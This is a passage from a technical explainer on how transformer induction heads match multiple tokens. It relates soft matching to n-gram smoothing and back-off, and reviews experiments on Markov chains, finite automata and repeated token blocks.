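B's probability is $e^4/(e^4 + e^2 + 4)$, or about 0.83, and D's is about 0.11. The final X is also a candidate, since the two tokens before it are known. The A directly before it doesn't count, because the head only matches an A two positions before the candidate. The circuit depends on word order, unlike a head that uses an unordered blend of recent tokens.

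Only the weight on the older token separates B from D. It makes B $e^{\beta_2}$ times as likely as D, or about 7.4 times here. If the older token has a weight of zero, B and D tie at 0.39 each, as they would with a textbook induction head. If both weights are 10, B gets more than 99.99 percent of the probability, so in effect only the exact match counts.

In Farrell's two-layer model, the average logit difference between B and D on a similar sequence was 2.65. A $\beta_2$ of 2.65 would produce the same difference in this circuit, although Farrell's model probably produces it in a less orderly way.

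### Why partial matches help

Exact matches quickly become rare as the context to be matched gets longer. A vocabulary of five tokens has 25 possible two-token contexts. If all of them were equally likely and independent, a sequence of 32 tokens would have no exact match for its last two tokens about 29 percent of the time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token contexts.

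A head that only counts exact matches has no basis for a prediction when there are none. When there is just one match, the head gives the token that followed it a probability of 1, which is far too high.

Designers of n-gram models had the same problem with word counts, and dealt with it by *smoothing*, which means adjusting the counts so that rare or unseen sequences get reasonable probabilities. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, use the example of a corpus that contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou". Adding one to every count gives both pairs the same probability, even though "the" is much more common than "thou". *Jelinek-Mercer smoothing* avoids this by mixing predictions from contexts of different lengths. For a trigram model, with the context A X, it computes

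$$P(m) = \lambda_2\,\hat p(m \mid \text{A X}) + \lambda_1\,\hat p(m \mid \text{X}) + \lambda_0\,\hat p(m),$$

where each $\hat p$ is a relative frequency and the weights $\lambda$ add up to one.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that their circuit computes a similar mixture. With the same match weight $\beta$ for every token, let $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$. A candidate that matches on two tokens then has the weight

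$$e^{2\beta} = (1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2.$$

It contributes 1 simply for being a candidate, $\gamma$ for each of its two single-token matches, and $\gamma^2$ for the match on both. Collecting these contributions over all candidates gives one prediction for each number of matching tokens. In the worked example, $\gamma$ is about 6.39:

| Tokens required to match | Number of matches | Total weight | Share of the mixture | Its prediction for B | Its prediction for D |
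|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3 | $3\gamma \approx 19.2$ | 0.29 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | $\gamma^2 \approx 40.8$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the shares by the predictions and adding them up gives 0.83 for B and 0.11 for D, as before.

Jelinek-Mercer smoothing shortens a context by dropping its oldest token, so it mixes predictions from A X, X and the empty context. The circuit also counts candidates that match A but not X, so B contributes two of the three one-token matches in the table, one for X and one for A.

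The mixture also adapts to the input, whereas the simplest form of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing uses fixed weights. Suppose the input is "A X B C X D E X". The pair E X is new, so the two-token row has no matches and contributes nothing. B and D now each match on X alone and get a probability of 0.39. Falling back on a shorter context in this way is called *back-off*. Katz's classical version uses only the longest context that has enough data. The circuit backs off without a separate rule, and with very large match weights it also relies almost entirely on the longest match.

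Weights that adapt to the amount of evidence also have a precedent in statistics. MacKay and Peto (1995) showed that they follow from a probabilistic model in which the distributions for different contexts resemble one another. Peto, in *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models*, gives the resulting formula for bigrams. It mixes the observed frequencies of successors with a fitted value for each word that is the same in every context. The weight on the fitted values is

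$$\frac{\alpha}{F + \alpha}.$$

Here $F$ is the number of times the context has occurred and $\alpha$ is a constant, so as $F$ grows, the formula gives more weight to the observed successors and less to the fitted values. When k = 1, the circuit's mixture has the same form but uses token frequencies from the input instead of the fitted values. However, its $\alpha$ is the number of candidates divided by $\gamma$, so $\alpha$ grows with the length of the input.

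This difference matters in long sequences. With a fixed match weight, partial matches increase as fast as exact ones, so their influence never fades. With five equally common tokens and a match weight of 2, exact two-token matches would get only about 42 percent of the attention, however long the input. The head would need larger match weights in longer sequences, or some other source of smoothing, to approach the true probabilities of a chain whose contexts are unrelated.

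### The BOS token as a source of pseudo-counts

The BOS token can be the other source. D'Angelo and colleagues represent it by a vector with the value $1/|V|$ for every token, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Attending to BOS therefore adds the same amount to every token's probability before normalisation.

If the attention score of BOS is $\kappa$, the formula gains a term $e^\kappa/|V|$ in the numerator and $e^\kappa$ in the denominator. They set $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha|V|)$ and let $\beta$ grow without limit, so that only exact matches and BOS still count. The prediction becomes

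$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha|V|},$$

where $N$ is the number of exact matches and $N(m)$ is the number of those followed by $m$. This is additive smoothing. It treats every possible successor as if the model had already seen it $\alpha$ more times, and these imaginary observations are called *pseudo-counts*.

With five tokens and $\alpha = 1$, BOS gets as much attention as five exact matches. Its share of the attention is 5/6 after one exact match and 1/5 after 20. The pull towards an even spread therefore weakens as exact matches accumulate, which doesn't happen with partial matches at a fixed weight.

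The effect on the example sequence "A X B C X D A X" shows what each setting does:

| Match weights (X, A) | BOS | B | D | X | A and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | No | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2, 0 | No | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Very large | No | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Very large | Yes, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Pseudo-counts from BOS make the prediction more cautious, but they add the same amount for D as for any other token, even though D has followed X before. Partial matches also act like pseudo-counts, but they add more for some tokens than for others. In the first row, they add about 0.18 observations for D and only 0.02 for C.

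It's unclear whether BOS plays this role in language models. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, it would count as much as 50,000 exact matches, so $\alpha$ would have to be tiny. A simpler reason for a head to attend to BOS is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model should act only after a trigger. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can get its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on BOS whenever there is no trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, solves the task without doing this.

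On this account, a head can attend to BOS without contributing anything, which fits the small value vectors that Elhage and colleagues found there. Attention on BOS would then weaken the head's output and leave the prediction to the rest of the model. In the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, by contrast, BOS contributes a prediction that all tokens are equally likely. Both mechanisms would make the head favor particular tokens less strongly when there is little evidence for them, so we can't tell them apart from the attention pattern alone.

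Language models come to depend on BOS. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that when a model was trained with BOS, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. But models trained without BOS also attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. The embedding of an ordinary word doesn't represent an even spread over the vocabulary, so the pseudo-count account fits these models less well.

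### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on order-2 Markov chains with five tokens. They drew new transition probabilities for every sequence, so a model could learn them only from the sequence itself. They compared three kinds of two-layer model:

- the circuit with its weights set by hand, apart from the match weights in some runs;
- the same architecture with trained weights, which keeps the copied tokens in separate slots;
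- a standard transformer with an MLP and 64 dimensions.

In the first task, the transition probabilities for each two-token context were drawn independently and uniformly from all possible distributions, so knowing what follows C X doesn't help predict what follows A X. The best possible predictor for this task is additive smoothing with $\alpha = 1$, by a general result in *From Markov to Laplace* (2025).

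Without BOS, the hand-set circuit did poorly on short sequences when its match weight was 100, because it only counted exact matches. It came close to the best predictor when the researchers let the match weight grow with the length of the sequence. They chose the weight so that partial matches would add about $\alpha$ pseudo-counts per token on average. For this task, with $n = T - 3$ candidates before the current token, their formula comes to

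$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{5}{\sqrt{1 + 125/n} - 1}\right).$$

The weight is about 1.6 after 32 tokens, 2.0 after 64 and 4.4 after 1,024. The formula relies on rough approximations, such as treating all contexts as equally likely. With BOS, the circuit came close to the best predictor even with very large match weights. The trained models performed similarly in both cases.

Partial matches carry no real information in this task. They help only because the tokens that follow them are spread over the vocabulary, which keeps the model from giving too much weight to one or two exact matches.

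In the second task, contexts that ended in the same token had similar transition probabilities, so partial matches were informative. All three kinds of model performed about equally well, and all did better than additive smoothing with any of the fixed constants tested. The hand-set circuit had only two trainable numbers here, the match weights for the two tokens, yet it did about as well as the fully trained models. This is good evidence that soft matching is sufficient for this task.

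However, additive smoothing is a weak baseline for this comparison. Chen and Goodman found that it performed poorly on English text, while Katz's method and a version of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing consistently did well. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) note that the experiment compares the models with count-based methods. For their own tasks, they instead calculate the best possible prediction from full knowledge of how the sequences were generated.

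One of their tests covers the extreme case of back-off, where the current token is new and even a one-token match is impossible. They used first-order chains with 64 tokens, in which all contexts shared a preference for certain tokens. At one setting, after 64 tokens, a transformer trained on such chains did 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess, which corresponds to giving the right token about 1.7 times the probability that a uniform guess would. Another transformer, trained on chains whose contexts shared no such preference, predicted almost uniformly. Each model had learned to use evidence from other contexts only if that evidence helped in its training data.

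In this situation, the soft-matching circuit would give every candidate the same weight and so fall back on plain token frequencies. In the setting with the most varied contexts, Feder and Urbanke found that a predictor based on token counts fell 0.21 bits short of the best possible prediction, while the transformer trained on these chains fell only 0.01 bits short. This transformer had eight layers and must have used something better than simple back-off.

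### What the attention patterns add

D'Angelo and colleagues also looked at the attention patterns, because a trained model could predict well without using the proposed circuit. In the models trained on the second task, one first-layer head copied the previous token and another copied the token two positions back. The second-layer head attended most to positions after a full match and gave some attention to positions after a partial match. The standard transformer showed the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on keeping the copied tokens in separate slots.

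The attention patterns changed with the task, as the theory predicts. In the first task, the model trained with BOS attended to exact matches and BOS, while the model trained without BOS spread its attention over partial matches. In the second task, the models attended to partial matches even though BOS was available. So the models appear to use partial matches when these are informative or when the models have no other source of smoothing.

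The evidence has some gaps. The researchers fixed the embedding of BOS at the neutral vector, so the models didn't have to learn a token that stands for an even spread. In the first task without BOS, the trained model's first-layer heads started out as copying heads and could change from there, so that run doesn't show that training finds copying heads from scratch. The standard transformer had 64 dimensions, while storing three tokens exactly takes only 15 with a vocabulary of five. The experiments therefore don't show how well soft matching works when a model has to compress its labels, as a language model must.

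D'Angelo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the second-layer head to check only whether tokens are equal, not which tokens they are. Relabelling all the tokens in these tasks leaves the training loss unchanged. If the starting weights are symmetric across tokens, the updates are too, so the weights stay symmetric throughout training. A table that compares tokens must then have one value for all equal pairs and another for all unequal pairs. The second value adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so the softmax cancels it and leaves only the bonus for equality.

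The proof assumes idealised training in infinitely small steps and a first layer that already copies tokens correctly. It also allows the head to compare any token in the query with any token in the key, even if their positions differ, so a head that matches tokens out of order, as the one in Farrell's model may do, would be compatible with the symmetry.

### Why the most recent token gets more weight

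In the second task, the models learned a larger weight for the most recent token than for the older one. They attended more to a candidate that matched only on X than to one that matched only on A.

The researchers generated the sequences in a way that favours this. They used a hierarchical prior, which first draws a "parent" distribution for each possible most recent token, then draws a distribution for each two-token context that varies around the parent for its last token. A X and C X therefore share a parent and tend to have similar successors. A X and A C usually have different parents, so what followed A C is less useful for predicting what will follow A X.

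The unequal weights also affect how well the head resolves ambiguity. Suppose the weights in the worked example are 3 for X and 1 for A, instead of 2 for each. B's score is still 4, but D's rises from 2 to 3. B's probability falls from 0.83 to 0.69, and D's rises from 0.11 to 0.26. So a head that uses both tokens but relies mainly on the current one can still give a substantial share of the probability to a candidate that matches only one. This would look like a weak preference for the longer match, although the model would be handling this kind of sequence sensibly.

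D'Angelo and colleagues show that contexts with the same recent token have more similar distributions on average. This makes it plausible that the larger weight on the recent token is optimal, but doesn't prove it. The best match weights remain unknown for both tasks. The symmetry argument limits the possible weights but doesn't determine which of them training will produce. D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper models, large models and natural text to future work.

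*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports supporting evidence from a pretrained model, Mistral 7B. Allowing for distance from the current token, positions after a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as those after a one-token match, and positions after longer matches received more still. In the soft-matching circuit, a doubling would correspond to a weight of about 0.7 on the second token. For some heads, the increase was about tenfold, which would correspond to a weight of about 2.3. The measurement doesn't test whether each further matching token multiplies attention by the same factor, as it would in the circuit if the match weights were equal, or whether these heads affect the prediction.

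## What small models learn from sequences with a known memory

Nobody knows how many tokens a perfect predictor of natural text would need to match. For an order-k Markov chain, that number is k by design, so researchers can train a small transformer on such chains and check whether it matches fewer than k tokens, more than k, or exactly k.

These experiments usually use new transition probabilities for every training sequence. If all the sequences came from one order-2 chain, a model could memorise its probabilities and predict each next token from only the last two. With a new chain each time, the model has to count which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens in the sequence.

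Feder and Urbanke call this best predictor "informed Bayes". It uses the rule that generates the chains, but infers each chain's probabilities from the tokens so far. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on such sequences, so the gap between its loss and a trained model's loss measures how much the model has failed to learn.

### From single tokens to pairs to triples

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on order-1 chains with two or three possible tokens. The models got close to the best possible loss in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to a long plateau, where the predictions closely followed how often each token had occurred in the input, regardless of the current token. After a second sudden drop, the models predicted from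 what had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. By then, the attention patterns in both layers were those of the textbook induction circuit. In one-layer models, the second drop in loss never happened.

On order-2 chains, models with three heads per layer and inputs of 200 tokens went through four stages, the last of which used the two preceding tokens. The input "A A B A A B A A B A A" shows how much the stages can differ. B should come next, and a model that simply used the relevant frequencies would give it these probabilities:

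| What the model uses | Relevant cases | Followed by (or equal to) B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.50 |
| Single-token frequencies | 11 tokens | 3 | 0.27 |
| What followed A | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| What followed A A | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

Because of these stages, the match length measured in a model that is still training may be shorter than the one it eventually reaches. On the plateau before the last drop, a model trained on order-2 chains would give B and D about the same probability in "A X B … C X D … A X". A researcher might conclude that it can match only one token, although a later snapshot of the same model would favour B. On a Markov chain, we can compare the model's loss with the best possible loss and see that it has more to learn. We don't know the best possible loss for natural language, so we can't tell from a flat loss curve whether a language model will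 later learn longer matches.

Attention patterns from the middle of training can mislead in the other direction, by making a head look as if it is preparing a longer match. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer in Edelman and colleagues' order-1 models attended more to positions an odd number of steps back (one, three, five and so on), although only the position one step back is useful for this task. The same pattern appears in their mathematical analysis of a simplified model, as a by-product of how the model learns to attend to the previous token.

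### Why training stalls at shorter matches

The simpler solution that models use during a plateau may delay their learning of the next one. Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that single-token frequencies carried no information, and the models then learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. However, changing the data could also have made the pairs easier to learn in other ways.

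In the simplified model, the two layers depend on each other. The first training step pushes the second layer towards matching equal tokens, but the first layer starts to favour the previous position only at the second step. A head that copies the previous token forward is of little use until a later layer compares what it copied. The evidence that full transformers also learn the second layer first was less clear.

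Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) give a more general explanation in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. They prove that a solution matching too few tokens can be a near-stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is almost zero. Gradient-based training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it makes very little progress there.

Suppose the true probability of B is 0.9 after A X and 0.1 after C X, and both contexts are equally common. A model that matches only X does best by predicting 0.5, which is too low after A X and too high after C X. Because the model responds to both contexts in the same way, the gradients from the two errors cancel out. To do better, it has to start distinguishing the contexts. In the construction that Varre and colleagues analyse, the head that could bring in the older token outputs nothing, and the second layer does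 not use that head's output. A small change to either one alone has no effect on the prediction, so both have zero gradient.

They trained a simplified two-layer transformer with two first-layer heads on order-2 chains with five tokens. Both heads first spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens, then settled on the previous token, and the loss plateaued. The model left the plateau when one head moved to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped to its final level. On order-3 chains, the plateaus again lined up with the losses of predictors that match fewer tokens.

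The proof applies in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, and it doesn't predict how long a model will stay on a plateau. It also doesn't require the shorter match to consist of the most recent tokens. When the contexts of a chain are unrelated, the older token is just as informative as the newer one, and under certain assumptions a solution that matches only the older token is also near-stationary.

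### What depth and heads permit

A model can only learn a match that its architecture can carry out. The circuit described in the previous section uses one copying head for each token in the search key, so a key of k tokens needs k heads in the first layer. *Transformers on Markov Data* gives two ways to match k tokens with one head per layer.

The first uses more layers. One layer combines each token with the one before it, so every position holds two tokens. The next layer combines each position with the one two steps back, so every position holds four, and the number doubles with each further layer. Holding the k + 1 tokens that the match requires takes about $\log_2(k+1)$ layers, and a final layer compares them. (The theorem gives $\log_2(k+1)$, rounded up, as the total number of layers, but this seems to leave out the final one. For a seven-token match it would give three layers, which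 the paper's own lower bound rules out for this kind of circuit.)

The second way needs only three layers, whatever the match length, but it also needs MLPs and layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the vector at each position. One head blends the last k tokens into a single vector, with weights that grow by a constant factor from each token to the one before it. With k = 2 and a factor of three, the newer token gets a weight of 0.25 and the older one 0.75:

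| Last two tokens | Amount of A | Amount of X |
|---|---|---|
| A X | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| X A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A A | 1 | 0 |

Every ordered pair gets its own vector, so the blend preserves word order. But comparing the vectors directly would pick the wrong match. A query for A X scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 against A X, and 0.75 against A A. Layer normalisation fixes this by giving all the vectors the same length. A X then scores 1 against itself and about 0.95 against A A. The gap is small, so the head has to multiply its scores by about 90 to give the exact match 100 times as much attention as A A.

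The construction needs three layers because, as in the soft-matching circuit, the query includes its position's own token and the keys leave theirs out, so each requires its own blend. *What One Cannot, Two Can*, by Ekbote and colleagues, removes one layer by letting the MLP turn the key blend into the query blend. The MLP identifies the oldest token, which has at least two-thirds of the weight, removes it, rescales the rest and adds the current token. Two layers with one head each are then enough for a match of any length:

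| Architecture | Layers | Heads per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2 | k in the first, 1 in the second | *Transformers on Markov Data* |
| Attention only | about $\log_2(k+1)$, plus one | 1 | *Transformers on Markov Data* |
| With MLPs and layer normalisation | 3 | 1 | *Transformers on Markov Data* |
| With MLPs and layer normalisation | 2 | 1 | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

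The two-layer proof assumes position encodings that depend on the distance between tokens, attention scores scaled towards infinity, and $6S + 3$ dimensions for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 300,000 dimensions, roughly 390 times the width of GPT-2 small. Unlike in the circuit with separate slots, the width doesn't grow with the match length, but longer matches require higher numerical precision because the newest token's share of the blend shrinks. In an eight-token match, that share would be about 0.03 percent.

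This also makes the construction an unlikely model of how transformers handle language. With k = 2, a candidate that shares only the older token with the query scores 0.9 after normalisation, while one that shares only the current token scores 0.1. The models in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gave more weight to the current token when partial matches were informative, as they often are in text. However, when Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model on order-3 chains with unrelated contexts, its first-layer attention increased from one position back to three positions back and then fell to zero, as in their construction.

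### What models of different depths learn

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Ekbote and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds an induction head, but their proof covers only order-1 chains and a reduced model in which most components are already set correctly.

In the training experiments in *Transformers on Markov Data*, a two-layer model with one head per layer came close to the best possible loss on order-4 chains, and a three-layer model did so on order-8 chains, the highest order tested. Edelman and colleagues' earlier single-head models did no better than a one-token match on order-2 chains. The later models trained for longer and also had MLPs and layer normalisation, so we can't tell which of these changes made the difference.

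The paper's lower bound suggests that MLPs and layer normalisation matter for the longest matches. It assumes that attention in all layers before the last depends only on position, as it does in an ideal previous-token head. Under that assumption, an attention-only model with $L$ layers and $H_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$ cannot form a head that responds most strongly to exact k-token matches if

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(H_\ell+1) \le k-2.$$

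With one head per layer, this bound rules out matches of four or more tokens in two layers, and six or more in three. The trained models matched four tokens with two layers and eight with three, so they must have used their other components or found a different kind of solution. The bound can't explain why Edelman and colleagues' single-head models failed at two tokens, because two is well below the limit.

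The two-layer language model that Redwood Research studied had eight heads in its first layer, so the bound only excludes matches of eleven or more tokens. Its induction heads still got nearly all of the benefit from a three-token window. The window was probably this short because longer matches did little to help predict web text, or because the model didn't have enough width to spare for them. The number of heads probably wasn't the limit, even though some of the first-layer heads had other functions.

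### Two previous-token heads in series

Researchers have also trained models on sequences whose memory has no fixed length. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used strings generated by random finite automata. An automaton moves between a limited number of hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. The current state determines which symbols can come next, but the last few symbols don't always reveal the state. Each automaton had up to 12 main states and 4 to 18 symbols. The model was given 10 to 20 strings from one automaton and had to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

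In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. On inputs of the form "A B C … A B", the layer 2 head copies A into the position of B. The layer 3 head can then retrieve both B and the copy of A at the position of C, so that position holds information about the two tokens before it. The layer 5 head attended to C. The model matched two tokens by chaining two previous-token heads, without any head that attends two positions back.

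The layer 5 head attended to whatever had followed the same two tokens, even when the automaton had been in a different state. A model that had worked out the automaton might be expected to attend to symbols produced from the same hidden state, which the head did not appear to do. Akyürek and colleagues could still train small networks, called probes, to predict from the model's internal vectors whether two positions shared a state, and these did better on transformers than on other architectures. The vectors therefore contained some information about the state, though a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

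The output of the models points the same way. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

| Compared with | Distance from a 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|
| Two-token matching with learned weights | 0.16 |
| Two-token matching with back-off | 0.21 |
| A standard algorithm for inferring the automaton | 0.31 |
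| The true probabilities | 0.36 |

The closest match was a small network that was given only how often each token had appeared and how often each token had followed the last one and the last two tokens. A two-layer transformer was closer to one-token matching (a distance of 0.20) than to two-token matching (0.25). These models were trained on only 2,500 automata. With enough training data, transformers predicted the strings better than counting did. The account of the layer 5 head is based only on attention patterns, not ablations.

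### Models that choose how many tokens to match

Most of these experiments use chains of a single order, so a model can learn just one match length. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains without labelling which was which. The models used one-token matches on order-1 sequences and three-token matches on order-3 sequences. They could have used three-token matches throughout, because any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older tokens make no difference.

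Bayesian statistics explains why this is the better strategy. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a long input of $T$ tokens, the evidence for order $s$ is approximately

$$\log p(\text{input} \mid s) \approx \text{fit}_s - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T .$$

The first term measures how well order-$s$ frequencies fit the input. The second penalizes the number of probabilities to estimate. With a vocabulary of three tokens and an input of 300 tokens, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3, so order 3 has to improve the fit by about 0.46 per token to make up the difference. It can't do this on an order-1 chain, because the older tokens add no information, but it will on a chain that depends strongly on the last three tokens if the input is long enough.

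Models learned to choose in this way only if their training data made it useful. A model trained only on order-3 chains still used three-token matches on order-1 sequences. The model trained on the mixture also used three-token matches on order-4 sequences, the longest matches its training data had required. On order-2 sequences, its predictions fell between those of two-token and three-token matching and were not clearly closer to either.

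Models learned one-token matching even when it helped on only a tenth of the training sequences. Three-token matching became harder to learn as the share of order-1 sequences grew, and when that share was very high, the models tended to use one-token matches everywhere. A six-layer model with 30 embedding dimensions learned one-token matching but not three-token matching, while all the wider models learned both.

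Matching is worthless on some data. Feder and Urbanke generated chains and controlled how much the next token depended on the current one. They trained one transformer on these chains and another on the same tokens shuffled, so the second could learn only frequencies. When the next token didn't depend on the current one, the model trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences, because it searched for a pattern that wasn't there. When the dependence was strong, the ordered model did 0.263 bits better after 64 tokens, almost exactly the 0.262 bits that the best possible predictor gains from order.

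Match length therefore varies between transformers, and can vary between inputs to the same trained model. The architecture limits how long a match can be, the training data determine which lengths a model learns, and the input can determine which of those it uses. For example, a model that copies after a one-token match on one input may require three matching tokens on another.

### When the useful token moves

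The position of the useful token can also depend on the input. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained models on sequences in which each token depends on exactly one earlier token. The distance to that token, called the lag, was constant within a sequence but varied between sequences. The transition probabilities were the same for all sequences, so the model could memorise them.

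Suppose a sequence contains only the tokens A and B, and each token has a 90 percent chance of repeating the token a fixed number of positions back, called the lag. The input is "A B A B A B A". With a lag of one, each token after the first would have had a probability of 10 percent, while with a lag of two, each token after the second would have had a probability of 90 percent. The lag is almost certainly two, so the next token depends on the last B and is most likely B.

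D'Angelo and colleagues describe a three-layer circuit that makes this inference. The first layer records how well each possible lag explains each token, the second averages these scores over past tokens, and the third attends to the token at the lag with the highest average. Trained three-layer models matched this circuit's performance and had similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only models couldn't solve the task.

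In the example, the third layer would put nearly all its attention on the second-to-last token, although which token it attends to depends on the rest of the input. The circuit doesn't search for an earlier match, so it isn't an induction head in the textbook sense.

### What these tasks leave out

A Markov chain over a few tokens repeats exact three-token sequences far more often than prose does. An order-3 chain with three tokens has 27 contexts, so each occurs about 11 times on average in an input of 300 tokens. The tokens in these tasks also have no meaning, so a model gains nothing by matching a word to a synonym, and knowledge from training rarely competes with what the input shows.

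The rules of a chain also usually stay the same throughout a sequence, whereas a text can change topic or speaker. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences made of two independent chains with constant rules, then tested them on sequences where both chains' transition probabilities changed after 256 tokens. At token 1,024, the predictions were still about 0.35 bits worse than they would have been without the change, because the model kept counting tokens from before it. The best predictor for unchanging chains has the same weakness. A model trained on text that often changes might learn to favour recent matches instead.

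Feder and Urbanke's largest models had 26 million parameters, and their largest vocabulary had 64 tokens. They also point out that the comparison with an ideal predictor holds only when the training data are fresh draws from a stable family of sources, and a collection of web pages hardly meets that condition.

Some evidence suggests that the lessons from these tasks carry over to text. Akyürek and colleagues built fixed heads that attend only to the token right after each exact match of a set length, and added them to language models with 340 million parameters. This lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on ordinary text by up to 6.7 percent. Longer exact matches can therefore help predict text, at least in models of this size. But because the heads were built in by hand, we can't infer from the gain how often language models learn to make such matches themselves.

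## Repeated and structured sequences continued without induction

A transformer can continue a repeating sequence without matching any tokens. In "A B C D E F A B C D E F", the right continuation of each token in the second block is five positions back. If every block in the training data has six tokens, a head that always copies from five positions back predicts every token after the first block correctly. Its match length is zero, and one layer is enough because the head finds its target by position alone.

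On blocks of six, this head looks just like an induction head. Both attend along the same diagonal, and both would get a perfect score on the repeated-random-token test. They behave differently once the distance changes:

| Change | Input | Copying from five back predicts | Matching the current token predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A B C D E F A | B | B |
| Shorter block | A B C D E A | A | B |
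| Token inserted between blocks | A B C D E F X A | C | B |
| Two tokens added in front | X Y A B C D E F A | B | B |

Adding tokens in front shifts both copies by the same amount, so this test only detects rules tied to absolute positions. Attention within the first block of tokens can also help tell a fixed-distance head from an induction head. A fixed-distance head attends five positions back even before anything has repeated, when an induction head has nothing to match.

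Text repeats at many distances, so a pretrained language model is unlikely to have a head specialized for one block length. The problem mainly affects small models trained on synthetic sequences.

A student project shows how easy it is to choose tests that don't separate the two mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Induction in a Tiny Transformer*, Mooraj trained a two-layer model on four repeats of an eight-token block and concluded that it used a positional shortcut. Accuracy collapsed without positional embeddings but did not fall under cyclic shifts or random prefixes. An ordinary induction circuit could produce all three results, since its previous-token head also relies on positions. Mooraj found little attention to the token exactly one block back, but an induction head would attend to the token after that one. The attention maps were diffuse, which does count against a sharp induction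 head. Varying the block length would have been a better test.

### Models trained on six-letter blocks

In an informal study, an experimenter trained three small attention-only models on 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. The first model had one layer, the second had one layer with smeared keys (which mix in the key from the previous position), and the third had two layers.

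In the smeared-key model, two of the four heads attended to the last few letters and made them less likely instead of copying them. The direct path from the embedding to the output also suppressed the current letter in all three models. The experimenter measured this by dividing the sum of a circuit's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a number near 1 for copying and near −1 for suppression. The direct path scored close to −1.

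Suppression works well here because the blocks are so short. After "A B C D E F A", the next letter must be one of the six already seen. A model that promotes all six and suppresses the last five (C, D, E, F and A) is left with B, without looking up the earlier A. Ruling out a few tokens helps much less when the vocabulary has tens of thousands, and the experimenter doesn't expect this strategy to matter much in general-purpose models.

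Elimination fails when a block repeats a letter, as in "A A B B C C". The experimenter found this weakness by analysing the weights. The smeared-key and two-layer models both had an average loss of 2.31 on such sequences, compared with 1.24 for the smeared-key model and 1.40 for the two-layer model on random test sequences.

Although these two models did about equally well on the test sequences, they behaved very differently on unfamiliar input. The experimenter showed them two different blocks in a row, such as "X Y Z R S T A B C D E F", and measured the loss on 12 further letters that repeated one of the two:

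| Block repeated in the last 12 letters | Loss, one layer with smeared keys | Loss, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| First (X Y Z R S T) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second (A B C D E F) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model strongly predicted that the first block would return, while the one-layer model did acceptably with either block. The experimenter describes the one-layer model as copying from five positions back and suppressing recent letters. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that only copied from a fixed distance would have predicted the second block and done badly when the first block returned. The one-layer model probably also matched letters to some extent, which smeared keys allow.

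### Varied blocks and a recurrent layer

Varying the block length during training makes any single distance unreliable. In 2026, another experimenter trained small models on repeated random blocks of 16 to 48 tokens, with a vocabulary of 256. They compared an ordinary one-layer model, a two-layer model, and a "recurrent" layer in which the second head reads the first head's output.

The ordinary one-layer model still learned a rough shortcut. Its heads spread their attention over the region about one block back, and its loss on the repeated part fell from about 5.7 to 2.8, equivalent to guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Its induction score never rose above about 0.06. Varied blocks therefore weakened the positional strategy but did not make it useless.

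The other two models learned induction. The recurrent layer learned it slightly earlier, but the two-layer model later developed sharper attention and a loss close to zero. Corrupting the keys did more damage than corrupting the queries or values, as the textbook account predicts. All three models, including the ordinary one-layer model, had learned to copy whatever token they attended to, but the ordinary model had no way to find the right token.

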